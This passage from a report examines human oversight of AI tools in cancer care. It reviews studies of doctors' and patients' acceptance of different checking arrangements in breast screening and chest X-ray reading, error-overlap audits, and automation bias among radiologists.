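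Zabolotnii and colleagues support their escalation layer by citing *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system of AI agents in three tiers modelled on nurses, doctors and specialists. The system beat other methods on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks, and clinicians' feedback raised its accuracy at medical triage from 40% to 60%. But Kim and colleagues found that removing the lowest tier reduced performance the most and that the system worked better with more capable models in the early tiers. This is evidence against putting the cheapest models first, since a case that the first model wrongly clears may never reach a better one.

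Clinicians and AI can also make errors on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting an AI tool, a hospital have clinicians and the AI judge the same cases separately, then count the cases both get wrong. In their invented example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases. The hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5%, so the AI catches fewer of the clinicians' errors than its accuracy suggests.

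They would also have clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and have a second clinician decide independently when the two disagree.

This is a good answer in principle, but the audits would have to be very large. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors, and auditing more cases or restricting the tool's use if the result is inconclusive. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and an AI whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few cancer centres could assemble 20,000 cases with known answers, and they might have to repeat the audit after each important software update.

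## Whether oversight arrangements change acceptance among doctors

Doctors may avoid an AI tool under any of these oversight designs. Much of the evidence cannot test whether human oversight makes doctors more willing to use AI, though its advocates often assume it does. Attitude surveys record what doctors say they want, but a doctor who calls oversight essential may still use a chatbot that nobody oversees. Accounts from doctors who have worked with a tool are more informative because they describe real decisions, but they cannot show how the same doctors would have behaved under another arrangement. To find out, researchers would have to offer doctors the same tool with different kinds of oversight, ideally assigned at random.

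Such comparisons appear to be rare, and there seems to be no randomised one of a cancer tool in clinical use.

### Comparisons of different arrangements

The closest experiment concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented system that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis over the next 48 hours. The 292 participants were mostly German medical students, and each read one of eight versions, which differed in whether the AI explained its result, whether its advice was deeply integrated into the clinical workflow, and whether the system required the doctor's signature.

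The signature made participants feel that the system threatened their professional identity, meaning their sense of autonomy, status and expertise. Adding explanations increased this feeling about as much (coefficients of 0.34 for the signature and 0.35 for explanations). Explanations also increased trust, as did deeper integration into the workflow. The researchers had expected the signature to reduce trust as well, but they highlight its effect on threat.

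A signature alone gives the doctor no more power over the AI and no more time to examine its output. The experiment therefore suggests that doctors may dislike being held responsible for an AI's advice. It does not show how they would react to a better check, and students reading about an imaginary system may react differently from oncologists using a real one.

British mammogram readers have compared whole arrangements, though only on paper. In May 2020, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2022), in *AI in breast screening mammography*, asked accredited readers about four ways of using AI:

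| Arrangement | Who examines the mammograms | Readers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | Specialists examine all of them, as now, and can consult the AI | Divided |
| Partial replacement | One specialist and the AI examine each one, and another specialist settles disagreements | Favourable |
| Triage | The AI examines all of them, and a specialist sees only those it does not consider very likely to be normal | Divided |
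| Total replacement | The AI alone | Opposed |

Readers preferred an arrangement that removes a human reader from each mammogram over the companion arrangement, which involves more human checking. Acceptance therefore does not simply rise with the amount of checking. Readers probably liked the companion arrangement less because it saves them no reading, and one respondent mentioned that AI could help with staff shortages. But they still opposed replacing human readers entirely. Doctors may therefore require some human oversight but, beyond that minimum, care more about whether the tool is useful.

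Only 87 readers responded, about a tenth of the workforce, and their views may have changed since 2020. They also disagreed about who should have access to the AI's opinion. About half thought the first and second readers should, and 68% thought arbitrators should.

Other experiments with doctors have varied factors other than oversight. In *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, von Wedel and Hagist (2022) had German radiologists choose between hypothetical products that differed in provider, application, effect on quality, time saved and price. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) gave 68 clinicians one of three cases, set in intensive care, emergency triage or oncology. Ratings of trustworthiness and responsibility did not differ significantly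 between the cases, but with only about 23 clinicians per case, the study could have missed small or moderate differences. A choice experiment with the public, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, did vary whether a clinician was involved.

### What oncologists say about responsibility and training

Surveys of oncologists at least show what they expect of AI and of themselves. In January and February 2026, Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues invited every cancer physician and oncology trainee in Luxembourg to take part in a survey for *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* (2026). Of the 42 eligible, 25 (59.5%) responded.

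| Response | Number out of 25 | Share (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to bear the main legal responsibility for AI errors | 22 | 88% (70–96%) |
| Have had no formal training in AI | 22 | 88% (70–96%) |
| Want structured education about AI | 19 | 76% (57–89%) |
| Support AI as a decision-support tool | 21 | 84% (65–94%) |
| Think clinicians should take part in developing AI | 21 | 84% (65–94%) |
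| Regard legal and regulatory uncertainty as a barrier | 16 | 64% (45–80%) |

The survey is small but covers much of a national profession. Even if all 17 people who did not respond had disagreed, 22 of the 42 would still have expected to carry the main legal responsibility. At least 18 of the 25 respondents must have both supported AI and expected to be blamed for its errors. Expecting liability evidently does not prevent doctors from supporting AI in principle, though it may affect how they use it. Only five respondents said they already used language models for clinical decision support.

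Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues think the respondents have read the law correctly. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, so national law still governs fault claims over AI-assisted care. The researchers conclude that hospitals cannot create trust by asserting that responsibility is shared, and they recommend validated tools, auditable use and indemnity for doctors. These proposals are sensible, and the mock-jury experiments described earlier suggest that doctors have reason to worry about liability. But the survey did not test whether indemnity or audits would make anyone more willing to use AI.

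An older American survey asked a different question about blame. Hantel, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, posted questionnaires to 399 randomly selected oncologists from November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and closed the survey in July 2023. They received 204 completed surveys, a response rate of 52.7% after excluding undeliverable ones. (A news report by Kusterbeck wrongly gives the number of oncologists as 2,024.)

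Of these oncologists, 90.7% said AI developers should be responsible for legal problems the AI causes, 47.1% named physicians and 43.1% named hospitals. This can be consistent with the Luxembourg result, because doctors may think developers should be responsible but expect the courts to blame doctors instead.

In the American survey, 156 of the 204 oncologists also agreed that they should protect patients from biased AI, but only 57 felt confident that they could judge how representative a model's data were. At least 99 therefore accepted the duty without that confidence. When the oncologists considered a case in which an FDA-approved AI chose a different treatment from theirs, the most common response, from 36.8%, was to present both options and let the patient decide. Yet only 23% thought that patients needed to be able to explain such a model before doctors used it.

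These answers came before most oncologists had much experience of language models, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Oncologists may still feel a duty they have little confidence in meeting, since the doctors in Luxembourg, surveyed three years later, also expected to bear responsibility and mostly lacked training.

### Trust from being able to contest the AI

A doctor who is responsible for an AI's advice needs some way to challenge it, which researchers call contestability. For example, a nuclear medicine physician can contest an AI's outline of a tumour if she can compare it with the scan, see that it includes inflamed tissue, and correct it. With practice, she also learns where the outlines tend to be wrong.

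Verma, Mlynar and colleagues interviewed seven specialists in cancer imaging for *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology* (2023). They concluded that the specialists' trust depended less on whether they accepted AI in general than on their experiences of contesting it. In clinical work, this meant that physicians needed to supervise the AI's results and processes personally. Even a doctor who is sceptical of AI could therefore come to trust a particular tool if she can challenge it and has learned to catch its errors.

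Seven people are too few to show how common this explanation is, but it fits a larger set of interviews in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 cancer professionals and one AI developer. Most were using, introducing or evaluating AI tools for tasks such as reading mammograms and outlining organs for radiotherapy, and a few did not use AI.

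Several of the professionals firmly believed that they remained responsible, but they did not see this as a serious obstacle to using AI on images. This may be because AI findings on images are easier to contest. A radiologist can compare the AI's mark with the mammogram, whereas an oncologist has little to check in a treatment recommendation given without reasons. This explanation would also fit the American survey, in which 81.4% of respondents wanted patients to consent to AI in treatment decisions but only 56.4% wanted this for diagnosis.

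How a hospital introduces a tool can also affect whether doctors accept it. In one case from the interviews, radiologists resisted an AI tool because nobody had informed them early in the process, although other institutions had accepted the same tool. The comparison is suggestive, but the institutions may have differed in other ways. Most interviewees had few opportunities to help design the tools they used. One said that clinicians who take part in development or early testing are often positive about the result, but admitted having no specific evidence. Another view was that clinicians should join only once the software works reasonably well.

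Clinicians who accepted AI did not always use it carefully. According to Khumalo and Alaqra, some clinicians are anxious about using AI at first but later become uneasy when it has not reviewed an examination. One interviewee had seen reviewers "just buy the AI's decision" instead of trusting their own assessment. A manager who measured only satisfaction would count the loss of the initial anxiety as a success, even if clinicians had also stopped checking the AI's decisions. Some interviewees wanted clinicians to do a set amount of work without AI to maintain their skills.

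Doctors outside oncology also want to be able to refuse AI advice, especially when much is at stake. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians in Atlanta. Three-quarters said they would trust AI for stable patients, but only 44% said so for critically ill ones. Of 11 clinicians interviewed, 10 preferred alerts that let them opt in to a suggestion. The alerts were mock-ups and the patients were hypothetical, so the results describe what clinicians expect to do. In Kenya, 26 of 33 health workers who used an AI tool for newborn care rated human oversight very or extremely important, according to *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*. Nearly all found the tool useful, but they had all used it with supervision,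 so it is unclear how much the supervision contributed.

### The chest X-ray programme in Singapore

The most detailed account of oversight in use comes from a public clinic in Singapore. In January 2025 the clinic began running every chest X-ray through Lunit INSIGHT CXR, software that marks possible abnormalities. For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of the 31 doctors there who had used the software, 10 individually and 10 in two focus groups.

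If the AI labels an X-ray normal, the primary care doctor can look at it and send the patient home without waiting for a radiologist. A radiologist still reports on it by the next day, another doctor reviews that report, and the clinic can recall the patient if the first doctor missed something. If the AI labels the X-ray abnormal, a radiologist reports on it the same day. The doctor can also request an early report on a "normal" X-ray or act at once on an "abnormal" one.

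When a patient has gone home, the radiologist is only on the loop, meaning they supervise the AI rather than approve each of its decisions. This is reasonable for a small lung nodule but less so for a collapsed lung.

The clinic's parent organisation had set the software to flag more X-rays so that it would miss fewer abnormalities. In the organisation's own tests, this setting had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%, and 91.3% of the X-rays labelled normal really were normal. During ten weeks in 2025, the AI labelled 177 of 587 X-rays normal. If 91.3% of those were also truly normal, about 15 would have contained an abnormality, although the true number depends on how common abnormalities were among these patients.

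One of the two main reasons doctors gave for feeling reassured was the institution's support. A doctor said the programme seemed more credible with the whole institution behind it, because he trusted the institution to have put in more safeguards. Many of these doctors also took the requirement to use the tool as a sign that it was legitimate, although earlier research had led Kuang and colleagues to expect people to use a mandatory tool mainly because they had to.

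The other was the radiologist, whom one doctor described as "a safety net for all of us". The doctors valued the radiologist's expertise and the shared legal responsibility. One said removing the radiologist would be unfair because the family doctor would then carry all of that responsibility.

Neither reason persuaded everyone. Doctors who doubted their own reading of X-rays still preferred to wait for the radiologist's report, despite the safety net. Others saw no need for change because the report usually arrived within an hour or two. Several noticed that the AI flagged too much, and they did not act on its "abnormal" results. One colleague complained that nobody questions instructions from senior people, and wanted staff to have a say before a programme starts.

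The study is somewhat biased towards favourable answers. It excluded doctors who had never used the programme, the interviewer was a physician, and one of the researchers had overseen the programme. That researcher stopped attending the interviews after two sessions so that participants would feel free to criticise the programme. The study did not measure reporting times, missed abnormalities or harm to patients.

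### How far the Singapore findings apply to cancer care

The finding probably applies best to the start of cancer care. Chest X-rays can reveal lung cancer, and a family doctor who refers a patient for tests depends on a radiologist in much the same way. An oncologist using an AI summary of a scan might also be reassured to know that a radiologist would check the summary before the tumour board met.

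The Singapore finding carries over less well to specialists who read cancer images themselves. The Singapore doctors were generalists with an expert behind them. Breast radiologists and pathologists are the experts, so the same safeguard would require a second specialist. Double reading provides one, but many hospitals want AI because they are short of specialists. In Singapore, the AI changed the order and timing of the radiologists' work, but they still reported on every X-ray. A service that used AI to reduce the number of human readers would remove the feature that these doctors said made the AI acceptable.

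Treatment decisions differ more from the Singapore case because doctors cannot undo a chemotherapy infusion, whereas a radiologist can correct a missed nodule the next day. An expert would therefore have to review the AI's recommendation before treatment, which would lose the time that the Singapore arrangement saved. The Singapore clinic's doctors also rarely needed the AI. One estimated that he ordered two chest X-rays among the forty-odd patients he saw in a day. A cancer radiologist might use AI on nearly every case and so have more opportunity to become dependent on it.

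One doctor in Singapore said that government institutions gave safety a high priority. Institutional support may also reassure doctors less elsewhere, and those at a hospital with a history of failed computer systems might take it as a warning.

### Effective oversight and visible oversight

The Singapore doctors knew that a radiologist would read every X-ray. There is no sign that they knew how often radiologists corrected the AI's "normal" results, or how quickly the clinic recalled those patients. Many assumed that someone had tested the software rigorously. They were right, since Singapore's regulator had approved it and the organisation had tested it locally. But doctors could have had the same confidence in an institution that had skipped the tests, at least until its errors were discovered.

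Doctors pay attention to the quality of the AI. One doctor in Singapore wanted to know its sensitivity, its specificity and the standard used to judge it. British mammogram readers gave little weight to evidence from vendors, and 60% considered independent prospective studies essential. However, a doctor can have good evidence about the software and none about the people checking it. None of these studies compared doctors' acceptance of effective and ineffective checks, so it is unclear whether doctors are reassured by the quality of oversight or merely by its presence.

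An experiment could test whether doctors respond to a radiologist's presence or to the quality of the radiologist's review. Researchers could offer doctors the same AI tool and randomly tell them that no radiologist reviews its results, that one does and catches 90% of its errors, or that one does and catches 40%. If doctors accepted the tool equally in both groups with a radiologist, and less without one, that would indicate that the radiologist's presence reassures them. If acceptance were clearly higher at 90% than at 40%, that would indicate that they respond to quality.

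If doctors' acceptance of AI depends on how good the checks are, a hospital that improves its checks will also win over its doctors, and a loss of acceptance is a reason to investigate them. If acceptance depends only on whether doctors can see that checks exist, a weak check may cause harm by reassuring them. Suppose an AI wrongly labels 100 abnormal X-rays normal. A careful doctor notices 60 of the abnormalities and the radiologist finds 80% of the rest, which leaves eight undetected. If the doctor looks less carefully because a radiologist will check, and notices only 30, then 14 go undetected. If the radiologist also relaxes because both the AI and the doctor saw nothing, and finds only half of the rest, the number rises to 35, even though both people still review every X-ray.

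Effective oversight can also fail to win acceptance. Doctors may not know about a background program that compares every chemotherapy dose with the latest blood test, so it may do little to reassure them. A required signature is visible and could help a hospital trace errors, but the sepsis experiment suggests that it may make doctors less willing to use the AI. Hospitals could make doctors' confidence better reflect the protection that oversight provides by regularly telling them how many planted errors reviewers caught and missed in tests. Some doctors would probably trust the AI less after seeing the results, which would be justified in a hospital with weak checks.

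## What oversight patients with cancer expect

Patients usually know less than doctors about who checks an AI tool, or even who would read their scans when no AI is used. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, surveyed 802 Australians eligible for breast screening. Only 21% knew that double reading with arbitration already takes place. Much of the research on what patients expect comes from breast screening, so many respondents have never had cancer.

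### Surveys on AI with and without a radiologist

In most of these surveys, women accept AI working with a radiologist but reject AI working alone. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 518 women who came for mammograms at a Texas medical centre in 2023. According to EMJ's *Majority Support AI-Assisted Mammograms, But Few Trust It Alone*, 71% supported AI as a second reader and 4.4% accepted it as the only reader. About three-quarters said they knew little or nothing about AI.

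In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so an AI second reader adds a check. In Britain, Norway and Australia, where two people normally read each mammogram, the AI would usually replace one of them. American support for an AI second reader is therefore weak evidence that British women would accept AI in place of a human reader.

Norwegian women seem willing to have AI replace one of the two radiologists who now read each mammogram. Holen, Martiniussen and colleagues (2024), in *Women's attitudes and perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence*, wrote to all 84,543 women whom the national screening programme invited over eleven weeks in late 2022. Those who replied preferred AI combined with one radiologist. Radiology Business reports that 64% would join a study of AI as decision support and 55% a study of AI as triage. But only 8,355 women replied,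 about one in ten, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

Singh, Crean and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 1,534 people at a Dublin breast clinic in 2024. Half had come about a symptom, and nearly a quarter had already had breast cancer. Their answers were:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
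| A radiologist and an AI tool may both read my mammogram | 61% | 13% |
| An AI tool may be the only reader | 10% | 67% |

Two-thirds of patients would prefer a radiologist even if AI were more accurate, and three-quarters would even if AI were more efficient. These questions made patients choose between a radiologist and AI, so they don't show how many would give up accuracy to keep a radiologist if they could have a radiologist and AI together.

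Attitudes also vary by country. The Australian study *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* cites a Swedish survey that showed strong support even for fully autonomous AI, and surveys from Britain, the Netherlands and Italy that showed much less. In *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, most of the women interviewed wanted radiologists to read mammograms without AI.

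### Experiments that vary the human's role

Pearce and colleagues ran a discrete choice experiment to learn what women would accept in exchange for more human involvement, which a survey question about AI alone doesn't show. Participants repeatedly chose between two hypothetical services that differed in several ways at once: who read the mammograms, how accurate the AI was, who owned it, how well its data represented women, how it used personal data, and how long results took.

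Statisticians can work out from the choices how much each feature matters. The table below compares other options with a service in which two specialists read every mammogram and can both see the AI result. The middle column gives the share of women who would choose the two specialists if everything else were equal, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Alternative | Share choosing two specialists instead | How much faster results would have to be |
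|---|---|---|
| One specialist and one AI | 57% | 10 days |
| AI as triage, with specialists seeing only images not at "very low risk" | 65% | 21 days |
| AI alone | 76% | 39 days |

Women currently wait about 14 days for results, but even eliminating that wait would not make up for triage or AI alone for the average woman. Women valued improving the AI's accuracy from better than 75% of radiologists to better than all of them slightly less than they valued having the two specialists instead of triage.

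But these averages combine groups that want different things. About 40% of the women cared most about accuracy and showed no clear objection to triage or even to AI alone. Another 42% were averse to AI, and about 95% of them would choose two specialists over AI alone. The remaining 18% objected most to foreign commercial ownership. The estimates for this group are hard to take literally, because they imply that these women preferred less accurate AI.

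Pearce and colleagues also predicted that, among women who had been screened before, attendance would fall by 5.3% if AI replaced one of the two readers. It would fall by 21.9% if AI were introduced at roughly its current accuracy instead of after it beat every radiologist. It would rise by 18.1% if the algorithm were local and represented all women, instead of foreign and representing most of them. Who owns the software and how well it works may therefore affect attendance more than whether the second reader is human. The accuracy figure is the least certain because it assumes an AI better than 62% of radiologists, a lower level than any the women had considered.

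Women and mammogram readers may want different arrangements. British readers surveyed in 2020 preferred replacing one of the two readers with AI over keeping both with AI as a companion, while Australian women in a choice experiment preferred, on average, to keep both readers. Readers have a workload to reduce, but the women in the experiment benefited from a smaller workload only if their results came sooner. The University of Aberdeen's *User Preferences for the Use of AI in the National Breast Screening* reports early findings from a British choice experiment, which also suggest that women prefer AI that contributes to decisions over AI that replaces people.

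### What women mean by human control

In *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025) asked 40 Australian women to explain their views on AI in breast screening. The women watched three short videos about screening and AI, then joined small online discussions in 2022. They set four conditions for using AI: people stay in control, good evidence shows that it works, women have time to get used to it, and the screening service has a convincing reason to change.

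All the groups rejected AI working alone, but they disagreed about what human control requires. Some women thought a person must look at every mammogram. Others thought people remain in control if they set the threshold for "very low risk" and spend their time on the difficult images. Evidence that triage was safe made little difference to women who held the first view. Some suggested that radiologists recheck a sample of the images that AI had read alone, much as Price proposes.

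The women also disagreed about giving AI results to both radiologists. Supporters liked it because two people would still read everything. Opponents feared that radiologists who could see the AI results would no longer form their own opinions, the same concern that motivates blind double reading.

In EDITH's sorting arm, at least one reader sees every mammogram, whereas in the triage that Australian women disliked, nobody reads the low-risk images. A woman who insists that a person see every image could accept EDITH's version, though she might still object to having one reader when other women have two.

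### People with cancer and generative AI

Patients with cancer have had little chance to say how chatbots and other generative AI should be overseen. Bradley Menz and colleagues reviewed the research for the *European Journal of Cancer*. According to Flinders University's *People affected by cancer need a stronger voice in shaping Generative AI* (2026), they screened 2,441 records and found 32 studies of what patients, survivors and carers think. Three of these studies examined views on accountability, and none examined views on safety, transparency, equity or preserving human autonomy.

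Most of the studies looked at cancer information or simplified clinical reports, and participants generally liked AI that made these easier to read. Their trust often depended on whether the answers seemed personal, emotionally appropriate and accurate. Of these, only accuracy affects safety, and patients may be unable to judge it. For example, if a chatbot kindly and clearly, but wrongly, tells a woman that her fever during chemotherapy can wait until Monday, she may trust it more than a blunt message telling her to go to hospital.

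A broader survey, *Patients’ Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care*, covered 330 oncology patients in late 2024, most of them in treatment. About 80% were comfortable with AI in screening and 70% with AI that assists in diagnosis. These figures do not show what human oversight the patients assumed there would be.

### Layers of oversight that heart patients described

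The fullest account of what patients mean by oversight comes from research on heart care rather than cancer. For *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) held online discussions with 42 American patients in 2022. The patients discussed hypothetical cases, such as a smartwatch that monitors heart rhythm and a hospital tool that predicts sepsis after surgery.

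The participants expected several groups to share oversight. A regulator such as the FDA would approve the tool. The care team would review its results, and one participant said trust would come when the team "agrees with the AI generated recommendations". Another imagined a board of medical providers and patient representatives that would set rules and monitor compliance.

Each layer could catch something the others would miss. For a cancer tool, a regulator might see poor results in the manufacturer's tests, an oncologist might notice that the advice ignores her patient's kidney disease, and a patient representative might ask why nobody has told patients about the tool. But Stroud and colleagues conclude that participants' trust in oversight rested largely on trust in the organisations responsible for it. Like the Singapore doctors' confidence in their institution, this trust can exceed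 what the organisations have earned.

Most participants were not worried about a doctor and AI disagreeing. Some would think better of a doctor who overruled the software, if she explained why. This is encouraging for an endocrinologist who fears the consequences of dismissing a false alarm, but these patients were imagining a disagreement and had not been harmed by one. The sample was also small and highly educated, as 34 of the 42 participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

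### Disclosure and consent

Two-thirds of the heart patients considered it important to hear about every use of AI in their care. In discussion, however, many wanted to know about AI that affected a diagnosis or operation but not about AI that booked appointments. They also wanted to know who made the tool, whether its makers had tested it on people like them, how well it worked, who checked it, what it cost and whether anyone would sell their data.

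Participants agreed less about consent. Some thought that agreeing to treatment already covered AI, some would sign one broad consent form, and others wanted to decide each time. Some of the Australian women in the discussions wanted to be able to opt out of AI reading, which would suit people with such different views. But opt-outs take staff time. If AI replaced one of two readers for 10,000 women, it would save half of the 20,000 human readings, not counting arbitration. If 42% of the women opted out and still had two human readers, the saving would fall to 29%.

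In a second Australian choice experiment, *Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2025) tested how information affects women's preferences. According to Monash University's *AI and breast screening*, women who received more information about AI's benefits supported it more and were less likely to avoid screening. This is a reason to explain the benefits, but a service could also raise acceptance by leaving out the drawbacks. A fairer test of disclosure would also tell women how many cancers the AI misses and who looks for them.

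Knowledge and acceptance often go together, but surveys cannot show that one causes the other. In Norway, the odds of trusting AI's independent assessment were 6.8 times as high among women with extensive knowledge of AI. For example, if 10% of other women trusted it, about 43% of the knowledgeable women would. One possible reason is that women who already like AI read more about it. In Dublin, people with education beyond school were more likely to accept AI alongside a radiologist, but also more likely to reject AI alone. Better-informed patients may therefore become more particular about oversight rather than more willing to do without it.

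Patients also want to know who is accountable for mistakes. In Dublin, 74% would hold both the radiologist and the software developer accountable for a wrong result they produced together. The women in Woode and colleagues' experiment also wanted clear accountability, and did not want developers to be solely accountable. American oncologists, by contrast, most often named developers as accountable. Telling patients in a leaflet only that "your doctor remains responsible" would therefore contradict what many of them consider fair.

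### What "a doctor checks it" leaves out

Suppose an AI tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers at two clinics. At one, a radiologist reads each image before seeing the AI result and finds seven of the ten. At the other, the radiologist has a few seconds to check each image the AI has marked as clear, and finds two. The first clinic therefore misses three cancers and the second misses eight, although both can truthfully tell patients that a doctor checks every result.

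None of the surveys described here asked patients to choose between a thorough check and a brief one. The 61% in Dublin who accepted a radiologist and an AI tool had no information about how long the radiologist would look or whether she would see the AI's answer first, so their support doesn't show that they would accept a brief check.

The phrase can also hide a reduction in human checking. A woman who doesn't know that two people currently read her mammogram may take "a radiologist will check the AI's reading" to mean an extra precaution, when the service has removed a reader. A more informative notice would state how many people read each image before and after the change, whether they form an opinion before seeing the AI result, and how many of the AI's errors they catch in tests. Many patients would not read all of this, so a short leaflet could give the number of readers and say where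 to find the rest.

### Stated preferences and actual behaviour

Pearce and colleagues note that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in breast screening, although answers to their survey suggest that services introducing AI would lose many women. In that experiment, 12% said they would not attend under any of the AI services they chose, and 57% said they always would.

The largest sample comes from a randomised trial described in HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading and excluded only 19 from the analysis. We can't tell from this how many women refused AI, because researchers also exclude people for other reasons, and the 19 would not include women who refused before assignment. But it is very unlikely that close to 12% withdrew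 after assignment, since the analysis included nearly everyone.

Stated and actual refusal may differ for several reasons. The survey respondents were asked about AI alone and AI as triage, while trials usually keep a radiologist involved. Women may also object to AI in principle but care more about having a mammogram. A low opt-out rate may also partly reflect women not reading about the AI. If 300 of 1,000 women read the paragraph about AI in their invitation and 5% of those opt out, the overall rate is 1.5% (15 women), although it might have been 5% if everyone had read it.

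Trials could separate these explanations. EDITH lets women opt out, and the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a trial of AI with one or two radiologists, which is close to what women who answered the survey in Norway preferred. Researchers could ask a sample of participants whether they knew about the AI, then compare how many in each group return for their next mammogram. Lower attendance among the women who knew would be a better warning than survey answers.

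### Patients' part in oversight

Patients already help to shape some of the research. Representatives of two consumer organisations co-authored the study by Pearce and colleagues and worked on its concept and methods. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, an NHS study by Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), lists a public engagement group among its authors' affiliations. Such people can improve the questions researchers ask, but authorship gives them no power over a tool once a hospital is using it.

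Consultation can also leave the final decisions to people other than those consulted. *Towards clinical implementation of artificial intelligence in cancer care* describes a cancer conference in Vancouver where 48 workshop participants helped to produce 265 statements about the benefits, risks and priorities of AI. The organisers reduced these to 100, and a 13-member expert panel sorted and rated them, deciding how much weight each one received.

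Menz argues that "designing AI for patients is not the same as designing it with them", and wants patients, survivors and carers to help govern the tools as well as design them. For oversight to be explicit in the sense used here, a patient representative would need a stated point at which to see the evidence, the power to delay or stop a tool, and a record of any objection. A seat on a hospital committee might provide these, depending on the committee's rules.

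The Australian women split about evenly between putting accuracy first and distrusting AI, so one representative could not speak for all patients. Pearce and colleagues suggest citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and try to agree on what would be best for everyone. A jury could decide, for example, whether a human must read every mammogram, and an opt-out could protect women who disagree with the decision.

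## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of cancer AI

Patients who accept AI because a doctor will check it are relying on the doctor to find what the AI misses. In screening, the share of cancers that both miss is the AI's miss rate multiplied by the radiologist's miss rate on the cancers the AI missed. For example, if the AI misses 10% of cancers and the radiologist misses 20% of those, together they miss 2% of all cancers. If the radiologist looks less carefully because the AI has flagged nothing, and misses 60% of those cancers instead, the share triples to 6%, even though the software is the same and a person still reads every image.

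A radiologist's overall miss rate is a poor guide to how often she will miss the cancers that the AI misses, because those may be harder for anyone to see. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, found that a recent version of a commercial AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose interval cancers between a clear screening result and the next round, and some were probably not visible on the mammogram. Even so, the AI did much worse on the cancers that radiologists had missed, so multiplying the AI's overall miss rate by the radiologists' would underestimate the share of cancers that both miss.

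The radiologist may also dismiss a cancer that the AI has flagged. Suppose she misses 20 of 100 cancers when working alone. With the AI, she dismisses five of the 90 cancers it flags and misses six of the ten it doesn't, for a total of 11. Detection can therefore improve even when oversight is weak, since she finds nine more cancers than she did alone but catches only four of the ten that the AI missed.

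### Radiologists given wrong advice

Recent studies question the common assumption that a radiologist and an AI will catch each other's errors, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies. In one of these studies, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

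| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread mammograms more than half the time when the AI's advice was wrong. The inexperienced ones were the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

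These percentages should not be applied directly to a screening service. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the radiologists were responding to a simulated AI rather than a working product. The advice was also wrong for 30% of the 40 mammograms, which might have made the radiologists warier than they would be of a tool that rarely errs. The scoring was strict, because it counted a rating as wrong even if the error would not change the patient's care, such as choosing the second-highest level of suspicion instead of the highest. Every mammogram came with advice, so the experiment compares right advice with wrong advice and cannot show how the radiologists would have done without any.

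In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 without AI to 14 with it, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Expertise seems to have protected these readers better than it protected the mammographers, though a modest effect could easily go undetected with 30 readings per group. False alarms are also easier to check than missed findings, as with the lymph-node slides described earlier.

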